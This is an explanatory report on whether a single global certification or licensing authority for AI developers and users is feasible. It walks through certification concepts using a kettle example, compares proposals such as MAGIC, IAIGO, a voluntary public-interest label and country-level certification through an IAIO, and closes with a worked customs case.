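# Whether a Single Global Certification Authority for AI Developers and Users Is Feasible

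## What certifying, licensing and setting standards for AI mean

A global certification authority for AI would be a single international body whose certificate AI developers, and under some proposals AI users, would need in every country. No such body exists, though some people want to create one. Others would certify countries instead of companies, leave it to national governments to grant permission, or rely on voluntary standards and private certifiers. The terms used in all these proposals come from older industries, where they have fairly exact meanings.

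A developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies an AI model. A deployer uses a model in its own product or operations, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with one. A user is anyone who uses an AI system, from a radiologist to a schoolchild. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it.

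### An electric kettle, from standard to recall

An electric kettle passes through most of the institutions that a certifier of AI would need. The first is the standard-setter, which specifies in writing what a product, process, organisation or person must satisfy. The standard for kettles comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a Geneva body made up of national committees. A technical committee last rewrote it in November 2024. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024) covers leakage current, moisture and stability, and now also how hot the outside may get and how strong the handle must be. The IEC describes its standards as recommendations, and independent certifiers, not the IEC, attest that products conform to them.

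People who need the standards pay for much of this work. IEC took in 36.1 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of that, 48% came from net sales and royalties, 37% from membership dues, and most of the rest from running the systems through which certifiers cooperate. The accounts leave out the time of more than 23,000 experts, most of which their employers pay for.

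Next, a test laboratory runs "type tests" on representative samples, usually destroying them, according to *Testing laboratories* from IECEE, the IEC system for electrical equipment. The manufacturer runs gentler "routine tests" on each appliance. So nobody has fully tested the kettle a buyer takes home, and the buyer trusts the factory to keep building the design the laboratory tested.

The certifier reviews the laboratory's results and, if they are good enough, issues a certificate, which is a third party's written confirmation that the product meets the standard. By IEC's count, the 95 national certification bodies in IECEE, working with 605 laboratories, issued 134,387 certificates in 2025. Under the agreement set out in IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*, members accept one another's results without repeating the work. Because of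 this mutual recognition, manufacturers do not have to start again in each country. The manufacturer normally pays both the laboratory and the certifier, which gives both a reason to please the manufacturer.

That conflict of interest is one reason for accreditation, which means checking and approving the certifiers. The British Department for Business and Trade's guidance, *Accreditation*, calls this "checking the checkers". Britain has a single national accreditor, the not-for-profit United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which judges whether laboratories and certifiers are competent. UKAS gets most of its income from the fees they pay it, and the government monitors its work.

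Taxpayers pay for the market regulator, which deals with products that are on sale or about to go on sale. In spring 2026 the German firm Zwilling recalled a line of kettles whose handles could come off. *ZWILLING JA Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles*, the notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covers about 113,440 kettles and lists 163 reports of loose or detached handles, with one second-degree burn. The Government of Canada (2026) also issued a notice. In Britain local trading standards officers led the case, and the kettles did not meet national safety regulations, according to *Product Recall* (2026). Officers can also act before a product is sold. In August 2026 they turned a different kettle back at the British border as a serious fire risk, according to *Product Safety Report* (2026). A certifier can withdraw its certificate, but it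 has no power to stop a shipment.

### Certificates and licences

A kettle sold in the European Union does not need a certificate. Under *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which applies to most mains-powered equipment, the manufacturer must meet the safety objectives but assesses the product itself, signs a declaration of conformity and puts on the CE mark. Lawmakers reasoned that the manufacturer is best placed to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. A manufacturer may still choose to buy a certificate to satisfy retailers or to sell abroad.

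Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for the testing, inspection and auditing used to judge compliance with a standard. In the official vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which IEC publishes with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a maker's statement about its own product is a "declaration", and only a third party's statement is "certification". According to the same document, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

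A licence, unlike a certificate, is a government's permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A doctor can keep practising after a certificate in a specialist technique lapses, but must stop after losing the licence to practise. Governments can make a certificate a condition of selling a product or getting a licence, and then a private auditor's decision can close a business. A global authority of the kind described above would depend on governments doing this, because its certificate would work as a licence and only governments could give it that force inside their borders.

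### Why certificates exist, and when they mislead

A manufacturer is the best judge of its own kettle because it knows things about the kettle that the buyer does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) base their account of certification on it in *AI Certification*. Buyers have to pick a good supplier and then check whether it is keeping to what it agreed. Both are hard with AI, because the systems are complex and opaque and users seldom have the data or expertise to examine them.

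Some properties, which Cihon and colleagues call credence attributes, can be detected only over many observations. One rejected applicant cannot tell whether a hiring system is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of its decisions can. Other properties, which they call Potemkin attributes, cannot be detected from outside, so someone with inside access has to check them. An example is whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release.

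A certificate that works also changes behaviour. In a summary of the paper, *AI Certification*, co-author Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compares a certificate to a university degree, which gives employers information about a graduate and gives the student a reason to study.

Cihon and colleagues warn that a certificate can mislead in two ways, one of which is that the certifier vouches for a developer that does not meet the criteria. They call this symbol-substance decoupling, and their example is "ethics washing", in which a company proclaims principles that it does not enforce. Their remedies are to reassess continuously instead of once, to use qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence as well as reading the applicant's paperwork, and to make failure expensive. They add that assessment should not be so burdensome that good developers stay away.

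A certificate can also be true and still do no good because its criteria are wrong, a problem called means-ends decoupling. A rule that requires a certain training dataset, chosen because it represents different groups well, holds developers back once a better dataset appears. A performance requirement can increase computing power and therefore energy use, shifting the harm elsewhere. Rigid rules can also stop a developer from solving the problem in a better way. More rigorous auditors would catch a false certificate, but they would not fix the wrong criteria.

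The evidence Cihon and colleagues cite on how often certificates avoid these failures comes from outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified firms were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that firms with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and the firms that applied may already have been well run. Some of the research also finds that richer firms adopt standards more substantively. The literature Cihon and colleagues review reports higher compliance under mandatory schemes but sometimes better value for money under voluntary ones.

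### What a certifier of AI could certify

An authority could certify a person, an organisation, an AI system or a country. The first three need different kinds of examination, so UKAS applies separate standards to certifiers of people, of management systems and of products.

Finland's *Elements of AI* course certifies individuals. Anyone who completes at least 90% of the exercises and scores 50% or more on those attempted gets a certificate. Over 500,000 people had signed up by 2021. The course is civic education, not a professional qualification. Cihon and colleagues rate the certification of individuals low on both of their tests, because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly and moral character is hard to examine.

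Certifying an organisation means auditing how it is run, as certifiers do under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Cihon and colleagues are more hopeful about the accuracy of this kind of certification, because auditors and companies both know the methods. They also note that companies can use that familiarity to game an audit.

Malta's government launched a scheme in 2020 that certifies an AI system for one use. In most cases the system must include a software "harness" to contain specified failures and a component that logs its activity and stores the record in Malta. Cihon and colleagues rate the accuracy of such certificates as "medium" in their text but "high" in their summary table. All their ratings are their own judgements, based on seven programmes, several of them only proposals.

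In jurisdictional certification, a certifier confirms that a country's oversight of AI meets a standard. The certifier examines the country's laws and regulators and leaves oversight of companies to those regulators.

The four positions in the debate differ in which of these they choose, and in who does the choosing.

| Position | Who decides | What they certify or license | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
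| Global authority | One international body | Developers, and on some proposals users | Yes, wherever governments enforce it |
| Certified countries | An international body judges countries; each country regulates its own companies | A country's oversight of AI | For companies, through national law; for countries, it depends on what they lose without a certificate |
| National licensing | Each national government | Developers, their models or particular activities | Yes, within that country |
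| Voluntary standards | Standards bodies and private certifiers | Mostly organisations and AI systems, sometimes persons | No, unless a law or a customer demands it |

Hybrids include consortia and self-regulatory organisations. A consortium is a certifying body that several states, companies or other organisations jointly own or govern. A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under government supervision.

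### How much of the chain exists for AI

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe a chain that runs from law to certification. Governments and multilateral organisations make the law. Standards organisations write the standards and the procedures for assessing compliance. Researchers and industry build the measuring tools, and developers and auditors carry out the certification. Agarwal and Nene argue that the standards, assessment procedures and tools in the middle of this chain are underdeveloped. A law such as the European Union's AI Act may require a fairness assessment of a high-risk system without specifying the method, benchmark or tool.

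In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group drawn from universities, auditors and companies judged the AI certification chain almost ready but not yet operating. Certifiers train staff and build tools only if they expect customers, and the group saw little demand. It also thought governments, not standards bodies, should decide what "responsible" AI should achieve. In 2025 ISO and IEC published requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, which gives accreditors criteria for assessing those bodies. But having a certification system in place does not guarantee demand. Malta had a dedicated regulator and a working procedure, yet it had received no applications when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021.

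### Four senses of "feasible"

Cihon and colleagues rate the feasibility of each type of scheme on a single scale that combines how well defined the object being assessed is, how much experience assessors have, and what the work costs. For a worldwide scheme, it helps to consider four questions separately.

Technical feasibility depends on whether tests and audits can distinguish a developer, system or user that meets the standard from one that does not. Such tests exist for kettles, but Cihon and colleagues reported in 2021 that methods for judging the fairness, transparency, safety and security of AI were still under development. They also doubted that it would be useful to certify a system at or beyond human level across many domains, since people might be unable to correct any problems the certifier found. They thought certification might still help while such a system was in development,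 and that an international regime might have a role if national governments were the developers.

A scheme is administratively feasible if the certifier can find the staff, money and time to assess everyone who has to apply, and to reassess them when their certificates expire. This depends heavily on the number of applicants and how often the technology changes.

Legal feasibility depends on whether someone has, or can get, the right to demand a certificate, inspect premises and confidential records, and penalise those who go without one. In the kettle recall, each country's regulator already had its powers under national law. An international body would need a treaty, or national laws that gave effect to its decisions.

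The scheme is politically feasible if the governments that must consent to it would do so, and would continue to consent after a decision against one of their own companies.

A design can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a parliament could have the legal power to require every AI user in its country to hold a certificate, but have far too few examiners to assess them all.

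## The case for a single global authority, and the designs proposed for it

People were proposing a single international body for AI well before today's frontier models existed. Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed one regulator for all applications of AI. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Supporters give several reasons for creating such a body, but not all of them support the same kind of institution.

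### Harm that crosses borders

A model can hurt people in one country while its developer answers only to the government of another. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, start from this problem in a proposal they first published in 2018 and then revised. They argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that national lawmakers have limited ability to control what their rules do abroad, and limited interest in doing so. Rules control a harm effectively only if they reach as far as the harm does. Companies that work in several countries also face conflicting national rules. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that AI development itself runs across borders.

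Stan Karanasios of the University of Queensland believes that separate national laws on deepfakes, biased algorithms or hacking cannot keep AI under control, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). He wants an international body modelled on the agencies for aviation and nuclear energy, with mandatory third-party audits of models. He concedes that this body would be imperfect but thinks it would be better than trusting AI companies.

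Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) agrees that AI's risks cross borders and calls for a law requiring government tests of the most advanced models before release. But it asks countries to align their testing, not to hand it to a single global authority. Cross-border harm is a good reason for governments to coordinate, but it doesn't by itself show that they need a single certifier.

### The race to relax the rules

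The usual candidate for that something more is competition between governments. Strict rules take time and money to follow, and developers that dislike them can move to a country with laxer ones. A government that wants the jobs and tax revenue therefore has a reason to keep its rules lax. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warn of an AI race among developers, countries and regional blocs that encourages all of them to cut corners on safety. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue similarly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that safer designs carry a "safety tax", so open competition between companies favours the unsafe ones.

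A game with invented numbers shows how the race between governments works. Suppose the AI industry is worth 6 units a year to two countries, which split it equally when their rules are equally strict or equally lax. If only one country relaxes its rules, it draws developers away from the other, and the split becomes 5 to 1. Each country with lax rules also causes accidents and misuse that cost both countries 1 unit apiece, because the harm crosses the border. Each cell of the table gives country A's net gain first, then country B's.

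| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays strict, A gets 3 by staying strict and 4 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by staying strict and 1 by relaxing. So A relaxes whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both relax and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by staying strict. More generally, if relaxing brings a country *g* units of business and causes *h* units of harm at home, the country relaxes whenever *g* is greater than *h*, however much harm it does to its neighbour.

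A global authority would end the race by holding developers in both countries to the same rule. But each country would also choose whether to join, and one that stayed out while its neighbour joined would get the payoff of 4. The members would have to reduce the payoff for staying out by more than 1 unit, perhaps by refusing to trade in AI chips with outsiders. Otherwise, each country would have a reason to stay out, and the race would restart.

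The race does not arise when *g* is smaller than *h*. Staff, power supplies and customers may keep developers where they are. A strict country can also apply its rules to everything sold there, as the European Union does with kettles, so that a developer gains much less by moving. Such sales rules protect the country's own customers better than its bystanders, since someone abroad can still use a model sold only in A to attack computers in B.

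Severe harm also removes the temptation to relax the rules. If *h* rises from 1 to 3, a country that relaxes alone gets 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 it had. A government that believes lax rules could bring disaster at home should stay strict even if its neighbour does not. This is a problem for anyone who cites both catastrophe and regulatory competition as reasons for a global authority, because governments would race to relax their rules only if they doubted the catastrophe or expected to gain something very large by running the risk, such as military superiority.

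Governments also deal with each other year after year. If A relaxes and B responds by relaxing for good, A gets 4 once and then 1 a year, instead of 3 every year. A gains from this only if it values each coming year at less than a third of the one before. But B has to notice that A has relaxed, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect violations to be hard to detect. This difficulty is a stronger reason for shared inspectors than for a shared licence.

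Nobody has measured *g* in these proposals. Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite no developer that moved to another country to escape AI rules. They also doubt that cutting corners on safety stays profitable for long, because unsafe products destroy public trust and with it the market.

### Scarce evaluators and repeated audits

Few people can examine a frontier model properly. Erdélyi and Goldsmith observe that regulators of complex fields generally lack the expertise and resources to manage alone, and that AI makes this worse because it changes so fast. Weaker countries may be unable to check frontier models at all, and they are also largely absent from international discussions of the rules. According to a 2024 UN report cited by UN Geneva (2025), 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance, and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one. A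 body that pooled expertise across countries would give those 118 assessments of frontier models that most of them could not produce themselves.

The number of developers to assess could be small. Hausenloy and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. If 20 countries each audited the same 30 developers, they would carry out 600 audits, while a single authority would carry out 30. With the same total number of evaluators, the authority could spend twenty times as long on each audit.

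That is the best practical argument for a global authority, but it has two weaknesses. First, some expertise is hard to pool. Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models partly because governments hold sensitive data, and a government that knows classified facts about weapons may not share them with an international staff. Second, countries could avoid most of the 600 audits without a single authority by accepting one another's results, as kettle certifiers do.

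### Organisations of states

The proposed designs vary considerably, and few include a certificate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, cites proposals for a framework convention, a treaty capping computing power, a consortium and the certification of countries.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith called their proposed body the International Artificial Intelligence Organisation, almost the same name as the body in the later proposal to certify countries. They compare hard law, which is precise and binding and gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce it, with soft law, which is weaker in at least one of those respects. They lean towards hard law in the long run, because states will be tempted to cheat. But because AI touches national security, states want different things, and nobody can predict how the technology will develop, they judge that a body with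 binding powers is "off the table" until states agree on what it is for.

So their organisation would start informally in a neutral country, issuing recommendations, guidelines and standards that no state has to follow. It might become more formal later, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did when it grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO). By 2020 they no longer insisted on a new body and accepted that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the UN's culture and science agency, UNESCO, could take on the role. If one of them did, they thought another institution would do more harm than good. The OECD would first have to find a way to represent countries outside its membership.

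At its launch, the proposed organisation would set standards but not certify anyone, although the proposal is often described as a plan for a global regulator. Its designers thought states would not accept a broader role.

An expert panel came closer to proposing global certification in May 2025. The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, had convened it to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). As The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) summarises the plan, an international system would certify AGI "security, development, and usage" and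 verify that systems are aligned with human values, stay under control and do not deceive. The panel also wanted a feasibility study for a UN agency. The Millennium Project (2026) repeated the recommendation a year later. The word "usage" suggests that some users would need certificates too, but the recommendation does not specify which.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a slower route, in five phases. National AI safety institutes would evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models during 2025 and then set up ways to share data and test models together. Governments would use the international AI summits to agree on safeguards and harmonise their national rules. The next phase would be to check what companies publish against the regulations and independent findings. Finally, auditors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring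 features on the chips. By then an International AI Agency would have something to inspect and people who knew how to inspect it, but the plan does not include a licence.

### Control through the API

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), Judit Bayer of Budapest Business University tries to do without a treaty. Her International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO) would deal only with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation because she thinks countries cannot agree on them. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation, and the European Union would bring them together.

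The organisation's power would come from the application programming interface (API), the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Each customer has an access key. IAIGO would keep a registry of the APIs that lead to high-risk models. If someone broke its principles, it could remove the API from the registry, have access keys revoked or publish the offender's name. Bayer also suggests a dedicated internet domain, .aiapi, run with ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, so that buyers could see which services IAIGO had certified.

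This would work better against customers than against developers. Developers already set terms of use for their customers and could cancel a customer's key at IAIGO's request. But an offending developer controls its own keys. IAIGO could take away its .aiapi address, though the developer could offer the same model from an ordinary one. Bayer acknowledges that unregistered APIs, cloned APIs and private systems would escape. Anyone can also run an open-weight model without an API. Delisting would hurt a developer only if customers or governments refused to deal with unregistered models. If governments had to make customers refuse, the design would rely on the state coercion it was meant to avoid.

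Bayer writes that she is not calling for "a single global regulator", but a mandatory registry of every powerful model would perform much of the same function.

### A global mark

A global certification body can also be voluntary. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a label modelled on Fairtrade, the mark for goods produced under decent conditions. The Forum implements a partnership that 54 states endorsed. Its label would go to systems the public uses directly. The provider that adapts a model and offers it to the public would apply, whether or not it developed the model. The Forum suggests that a second scheme could cover the underlying models.

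An applicant would first assess itself, partly to learn what it needs to fix. An accredited certifier would then examine the applicant and pass or fail it. The criteria include a public commitment to human rights, working conditions, fair use of data, privacy, access for outside researchers and a say for affected groups in how the system develops.

The Forum leaves safety, cybersecurity and risk management out of its label. It calls them crucial, but it wants the label to be narrow and notes that practice in those areas keeps changing. It also argues that if the public takes part in development, decisions about safety will already reflect the public interest. The public can decide which risks are acceptable, but even a well-run consultation cannot reveal whether a model can break into a power company's network, so a provider could deserve the label and still offer a dangerous system.

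Fairtrade is also a modest precedent. The Forum describes it as still something of a niche product, and reports that only 5% of the world's forests are certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, a similar scheme for timber. The Forum sees little public demand for responsible AI so far, but it hopes governments will write the label into their purchasing rules and trade agreements, which would make it compulsory in practice for many sellers.

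Abhinav Somani, then chief executive of Leverton, proposed something similar in an opinion article for VentureBeat around 2019, but for the opposite reason. He thought governments were too slow and too ignorant to regulate AI. Under his proposal, an independent global body would instead certify organisations every year, and businesses would refuse to deal with those that had no certificate.

### A consortium that builds the AI itself

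Hausenloy and colleagues go much further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would also police everyone else's AI work.

Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. The paper suggests 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It also sketches a version with two limits, in which national regulators would closely monitor runs above the lower limit, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. The limits would have to fall as better algorithms got more out of each operation. Over time, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The export ban is aimed at any country that hopes to get the payoff of 4 in the game above.

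The consortium's researchers would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would build more capable systems only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Anyone could still legally build narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection.

In a companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil promise "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI through MAGIC, but Hausenloy and colleagues include no voting rules in their proposal that would ensure it. They also deliberately set political feasibility aside, sketching only a path in which the United States and a few other countries first ban large training runs and then build a treaty on those bans. They concede that centralising safety research might slow it down, since many groups trying different approaches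 would probably make faster progress.

### Authority and consortium compared

A certifier has to inspect other developers' models, whereas a consortium with a monopoly would own the models and only have to check that nobody else is building any. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers such an "International Monopoly", which many scholars and policymakers preferred for nuclear technology in the early atomic age. It finds that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than restrictions on many separate developers, but could reduce national sovereignty.

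The consortium also gives up the separation between developer and certifier that certification exists to provide. MAGIC would decide whether its own systems were safe enough to extend, and the proposal names no outside certifier. A certification authority and a consortium would both concentrate power, but the consortium would also concentrate the technology.

| | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation | IAIGO | Public interest mark | MAGIC |
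|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | States lead; industry and academics take part | States, companies, researchers and civil society, equally | A non-profit led by civil society, half from the Global South | States, by treaty; open to all |
| Voting | Unspecified | States can veto basic standards but not technical enforcement; the rest is unspecified | States and AI providers get a non-voting role or a seat that cannot block decisions | Unspecified |
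| Funding | Unspecified | Unspecified | Grants at first, then fees from certified providers | Member states, in unspecified shares |
| Access to models | None at first | Through the API; access to the model itself is unspecified | Outside auditors and vetted researchers examine the system | Owns the models; cloud companies track other training runs |
| Revocation | Issues nothing to revoke | Removal from the registry, loss of keys, public listing | Warnings, then loss of the label | No certificate; large training runs elsewhere are illegal |
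| Appeal | Perhaps dispute resolution later | A right of appeal, to an unspecified body | A dispute procedure, as in older labels | Unspecified |

The voluntary mark is the most fully worked out of the four designs, probably because its designers could copy from Fairtrade and forestry certification. The two designs aimed at preventing catastrophe grant the most drastic powers and have the least detailed rules for using them.

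### One developer's application

Suppose a developer in Toronto plans to build a frontier model and sell access to it in 60 countries, including to hospitals. Suppose also that a global authority exists that combines the best parts of these proposals.

Some gaps in the authority's rulebook would be normal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out an agreement to restrict AI development, points out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the details of inspection for each country to settle later with the inspectors. That precedent justifies postponing decisions about forms and fees, but not questions that decide whether a state would sign at all.

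The developer first has to find out whether it needs a certificate. Hausenloy and colleagues would measure the computing power used in training. Bayer refers to high-risk models without saying how to measure the risk. The draft treaty has numerical thresholds, which its annotations describe as guesses. So the scheme's scope is unspecified, and so is who may change it as the technology improves.

The proposals also differ on timing. Hausenloy and colleagues object to evaluating a system only once it exists, because it may improve rapidly during training, and they want someone to have the power to stop the run. Bayer wants the risks dealt with before deployment, which may be months later. If the Toronto company must apply before training, the certifier has no model to test and can examine only the plan, the security and the people. If it applies afterwards, the dangerous system already exists.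 A sensible authority would probably require both, but none of the designs sets out a two-stage procedure.

Under the Forum's proposal, the company fills in a self-assessment and pays two fees, one to the certifier and one to the scheme's owner. The proposal doesn't specify the amounts or how long the certifier has to reply. Bayer offers no funding model, so it is unclear who would pay IAIGO's examiners.

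The Forum says that an outside auditor can properly assess a highly capable system only with access to it. It does not specify how far that access goes, such as whether the auditor may copy the trained parameters, or what happens if Canadian security law forbids showing something to a foreign examiner. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, signed by more than 100 experts, would help here. According to *Human Resources Director*, the signatories ask for the access a senior employee has, full control over what they publish, protection from retaliation and no payment that depends on the findings. The letter concerns evaluators invited by companies, but a global certifier could adopt the same conditions.

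Under Bayer's rules, the Canadian government could veto a basic standard before it took effect but could not block a refusal to certify afterwards, which is a sensible protection against favouritism. The rules do not specify the passing score for catastrophic risk, or the majority needed to issue a certificate when companies, states, researchers and campaigners have equal representation.

The most serious gap in the designs is that none specifies the law each of the 60 countries would need to give the company's certificate force. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation would only make recommendations, the Forum relies on buyers, and Bayer relies on the registry. The company could therefore pass, hold a global certificate and still need permission from all 60 countries, and it would lose the saving from avoiding repeated audits.

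Surveillance begins once the model is on sale. Like older labels, the Forum's proposal includes regular audits, a way for outsiders to report problems and a public list of certified systems. Its certificates would presumably also expire, as those of older labels do. Somani proposes annual renewal. Unlike a kettle's design, a model can change every few weeks, so an annual certificate would soon be out of date. If the company gives its model the ability to operate a computer on its own in the fourth month, the proposals do not specify whether it is still the same product or a new one.

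In the seventh month a researcher shows that the model will help strangers break into hospital networks. Bayer's proposal covers such emergencies more fully than the others do. IAIGO would have a rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board that could meet within hours. Bayer does not specify whether they could suspend a certificate themselves or only advise someone else to do so.

If the authority revokes the certificate, the company's API is removed from the registry and its customers' keys stop working. Those customers include hospitals that may use the model every day, and no proposal gives them time to switch to another one. If the company has already published the trained parameters, existing copies will keep working after the revocation.

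Bayer gives the company the right to appeal, and the Forum points to the dispute procedures of existing labels. Neither says how long an appeal may take or whether the model stays offline in the meantime. A company that loses its sales in 60 countries may not survive a slow appeal, even if it wins.

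## The proposal to certify countries instead of companies

Under the designs for a global authority, the Toronto developer could hold a certificate and still need permission from 60 governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than developers against an agreed minimum standard. The Toronto developer would apply to a Canadian regulator for a licence. If the IAIO had certified Canada, the other certified countries would let the developer's products in.

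Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues also borrow from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

### Why countries, and why only civilian AI

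The main reason for certifying countries is to protect developers' secrets. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an examiner may need to know how the developer trained it and how it works inside. International staff could pass that knowledge to rival states, as some are believed to have done at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Trager and colleagues therefore want each country's own regulator to deal with its developers and act as a "firewall", giving the IAIO evidence about its oversight without revealing the developers' methods. They also expect national regulators to act faster than a body that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does.

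Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall has a gap, because the people who write the standards need to know about the latest techniques. Suppose the standard covers any model that takes more than 10^24 operations to train, and a developer finds an algorithm that achieves the same result with a tenth as many. A model that used to need 5 × 10^24 operations now needs 5 × 10^23, so the standard no longer covers it. The developer's government may know this and have good reasons not to tell anyone. Trager and colleagues suggest that the government could brief only the IAIO's director and a few staff, or recommend a tighter limit without explaining why. They don't expect either option to solve the problem completely.

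The proposal covers only civilian AI, meaning all AI except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Companies were well ahead of governments when it was written. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government about $3 billion. Leading countries were also already discussing civilian rules, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. The paper expresses the hope that civilian safety rules will eventually become the minimum that people expect of military systems too.

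### From an agreed minimum to a closed market

Countries would first agree on minimum standards, probably for threats to public safety, but could still disagree about matters such as privacy. They would not all have to agree at once. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start.

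Each country would then write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues leave the method open but sketch a system with three licences. A developer would need one for each model above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, and another for the company itself, based on its security and record. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. They could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers, so a company that avoided the regulator would have trouble finding anywhere to train its model.

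Next, the IAIO would audit the country to check that its law includes the standards and that its regulator can reliably enforce them. A country too small or poor to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still impose any penalties itself.

Finally, the IAIO would certify the country or refuse. Members would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. An exporter could still refuse to send chips to a certified country for other reasons.

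Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes "basic" enforcement, in which each member chooses whether to impose these restrictions, from "strong" enforcement, in which a country must put them into law before the IAIO will certify it. The basic version tempts each member to leave the punishing to others, while under the strong version punishment is automatic unless members change their laws. In the game between countries A and B, this would lower the payoff for staying out without members having to decide each time. But the strong version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key market could set off a cascade that weakens or destroys it.

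Harack says that none of this requires a treaty. Trager and colleagues describe the IAIO as an independent non-profit, though they also consider a UN agency and a public-private partnership. They doubt that the UN is the right place for it because the permanent members of the Security Council have different interests in AI. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for an organisation of governments in which experts and civil society take part.

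This choice also affects which places the IAIO could certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes Taiwan, which makes and enforces its own AI rules but is not a UN member. It also covers some subnational jurisdictions, such as Dubai and its financial centre. A scheme that controls chips can hardly exclude Taiwan, which an independent body could certify more easily than a UN agency could.

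### A phone at the border

Suppose a company in a certified country makes phones containing a model trained in an uncertified country, and a shipment of them reaches a member's border. The usual customs paperwork covers what the goods are, what they are worth and where they were made, but not where the model was trained. Inspecting the model file would not reliably reveal this either.

Trager and colleagues do not work through such a case. To apply their rule, customs would need to know at least the following:

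| Question | Who might know | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the phone use? | The phone maker | The phone downloads another model later, or sends requests to one abroad |
| Does the ban cover them? | The regulator that holds the training records | A small model may derive from a large one |
| Where did each developer train its model? | The developer and the data centre | Training may have taken place in several countries |
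| Was that country certified? | The IAIO | It may have gained or lost its certificate since the training |
| Is the model on the phone the declared one? | A laboratory that compares the files | Even a harmless update changes the file |

The second question could decide the case. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). A phone-sized model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a fifth of the threshold in the licensing sketch, so a ban limited to frontier models would not apply to the phone.

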